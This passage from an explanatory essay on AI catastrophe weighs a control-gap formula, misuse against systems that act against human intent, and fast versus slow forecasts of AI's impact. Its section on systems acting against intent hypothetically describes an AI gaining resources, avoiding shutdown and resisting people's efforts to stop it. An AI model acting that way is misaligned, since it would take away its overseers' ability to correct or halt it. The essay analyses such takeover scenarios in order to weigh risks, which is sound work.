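Here C_AI is the relevant capabilities of AI systems at time t, and C_control is people's ability to understand, monitor and stop those systems. Neither has an agreed unit, so the formula is only shorthand. The gap can widen without control having failed, because the initial margin of safety may have been large. It may also be too wide already, even if it is steady.

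### Misuse, and systems that act against human intent

AI could contribute to a catastrophe while doing exactly what its user wants. It would need little independence, because the user would choose the goal and rely on AI only for the skills they lack. The most worrying uses involve something that spreads by itself, such as an engineered pathogen. Even a pathogen would be unlikely to cause extinction, and very few people would want it to. Misuse by someone who hopes to rule would more probably lead to tyranny than extinction, because they would need people to rule over.

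In the other route, a system acts against what its developers and users intended, which doesn't require it to be conscious or hate anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that gaining resources or avoiding being switched off may help a system achieve almost any goal, though whether it does either depends on its design and the limits people set. To threaten humanity, the system would also need access to important equipment or institutions, the ability to keep going when people tried to stop it, and enough planning skill to overcome their resistance. The Zero Energy test is evidence of skill at one kind of task, but not of disobedience, because the researchers had asked the models to break in.

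This second route makes total harm easier to imagine because a capable system that still had a reason to oppose people could keep interfering with survivors as they tried to rebuild, whereas soot falls out of the sky and epidemics run out of people to infect. It also wouldn't require a human who wanted everyone dead. Both points depend on systems far more independent than any demonstrated in these tests.

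Nielsen thinks that people pay too much attention to whether AI obeys, and that how much power it gives its user or itself matters more. A perfectly obedient system could do terrible damage if it served Vladimir Putin or a cult like Aum Shinrikyo. He gives the example of brain-computer interfaces, which some people hope would help humanity keep up with AI. They might help against a rogue system but also give dangerous people new abilities.

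Nielsen is right that the upper limit on harm depends on what the technology can do, but who controls it still affects how likely the worst outcome is and what form it takes. The risk differs depending on whether an AI system obeys one cautious government, a million strangers, or nobody. Making AI obedient would prevent a catastrophe caused by a system acting against human instructions, but not one caused by people who instruct it to do harm.

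He also gives three reasons why a fully documented route to extinction may never appear. If people can already describe a route in detail, discovering it does not take superhuman intelligence. A convincing warning would probably lead people to prevent the disaster. And people who know of a dangerous method have good reason not to publish it. The lack of a complete account therefore would not show that people were safe, which weakens the demand for evidence at every stage. But someone could use the same reasons to defend any prediction of doom, however poor. Evidence about the separate stages is the best compromise, since researchers can test how well networks resist attack or how quickly services recover without publishing a plan for destroying the world.

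### Whether people and institutions set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and consider it a transformative technology. But they argue that how fast society changes will depend more on human and organisational change than on those abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet rather than to a new species.

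Medicine is their main example. AI may well find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials take years. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast and testing stays the same, the total falls by 30 percent, from 12 years to 8.4. Kapoor and colleagues want people to ask how testing could become faster, for instance by using more computer simulations, and how regulators should change.

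They also doubt that AI will soon take over AI research. They see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with answers that are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first experiments, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers by leading AI agents. The Riemann proof fits this pattern because a computer could check each step, so it doesn't show that AI can choose a research programme or run a hospital equally well.

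The case is strongest for benefits, which usually require people to change what they do. A doctor has to prescribe a new drug, for example, and a patient has to take it. An attacker can do harm without the victim's organisation adopting anything. Slow institutions may therefore delay AI's benefits more than its dangers. But attackers also face delays, because they need money, skill and a reason to attack. This may be why they have left nearly 99 percent of the published flaws unexploited.

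Kapoor and colleagues partly accept the difficulty. Because they expect capable models to remain widely available, they favour many kinds of defence rather than relying on keeping AI out of the wrong hands or making it obedient. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of these defences. The PHP episode supports their view because, although the flaw was in the software, much of the disruption came from operators who did not know what they were running. Resilience works less well against a catastrophe that leaves no unharmed region to start the recovery.

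### What each side predicts

If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, AI that can replace researchers will produce roughly a century's worth of new technology within a decade. People will have to make decisions about new weapons and new concentrations of power faster than their institutions can manage, and they will have to make some of those decisions before AI is trustworthy enough to help. Nielsen adds that someone will probably discover a recipe for ruin eventually, and that AI will make this happen sooner.

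Kapoor and colleagues predict rapid progress in the laboratory and slower change outside it. They expect AI to keep succeeding at tasks that a computer can score, while open-ended research, medicine and government change only as fast as the people in them do. How much harm AI does will depend heavily on how well societies have prepared.

Some of this can be tested within a few years. The faster forecast would look better if experts began to accept research that AI agents had planned and carried out alone, and if the time from a new drug's discovery to its approval fell several-fold. If experts kept rejecting such research and drug development took as long as it does now, that would favour the slower forecast. We couldn't infer from either result how large the worst event could be, because one dangerous discovery could come even during slow progress.

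Both sides nonetheless recommend starting work on institutions now. MacAskill and Moorhouse want better tools for collective decisions and safeguards against any small group seizing power. Kapoor and colleagues want reforms that help existing institutions adapt. Replacing the weak cryptography is an early test of both ideas, because the solution exists and the remaining work is mostly organisational. Two of the most advanced AI companies expect to finish in the first half of 2027. Hospitals, banks and local governments may take longer because they have fewer engineers and older computers.
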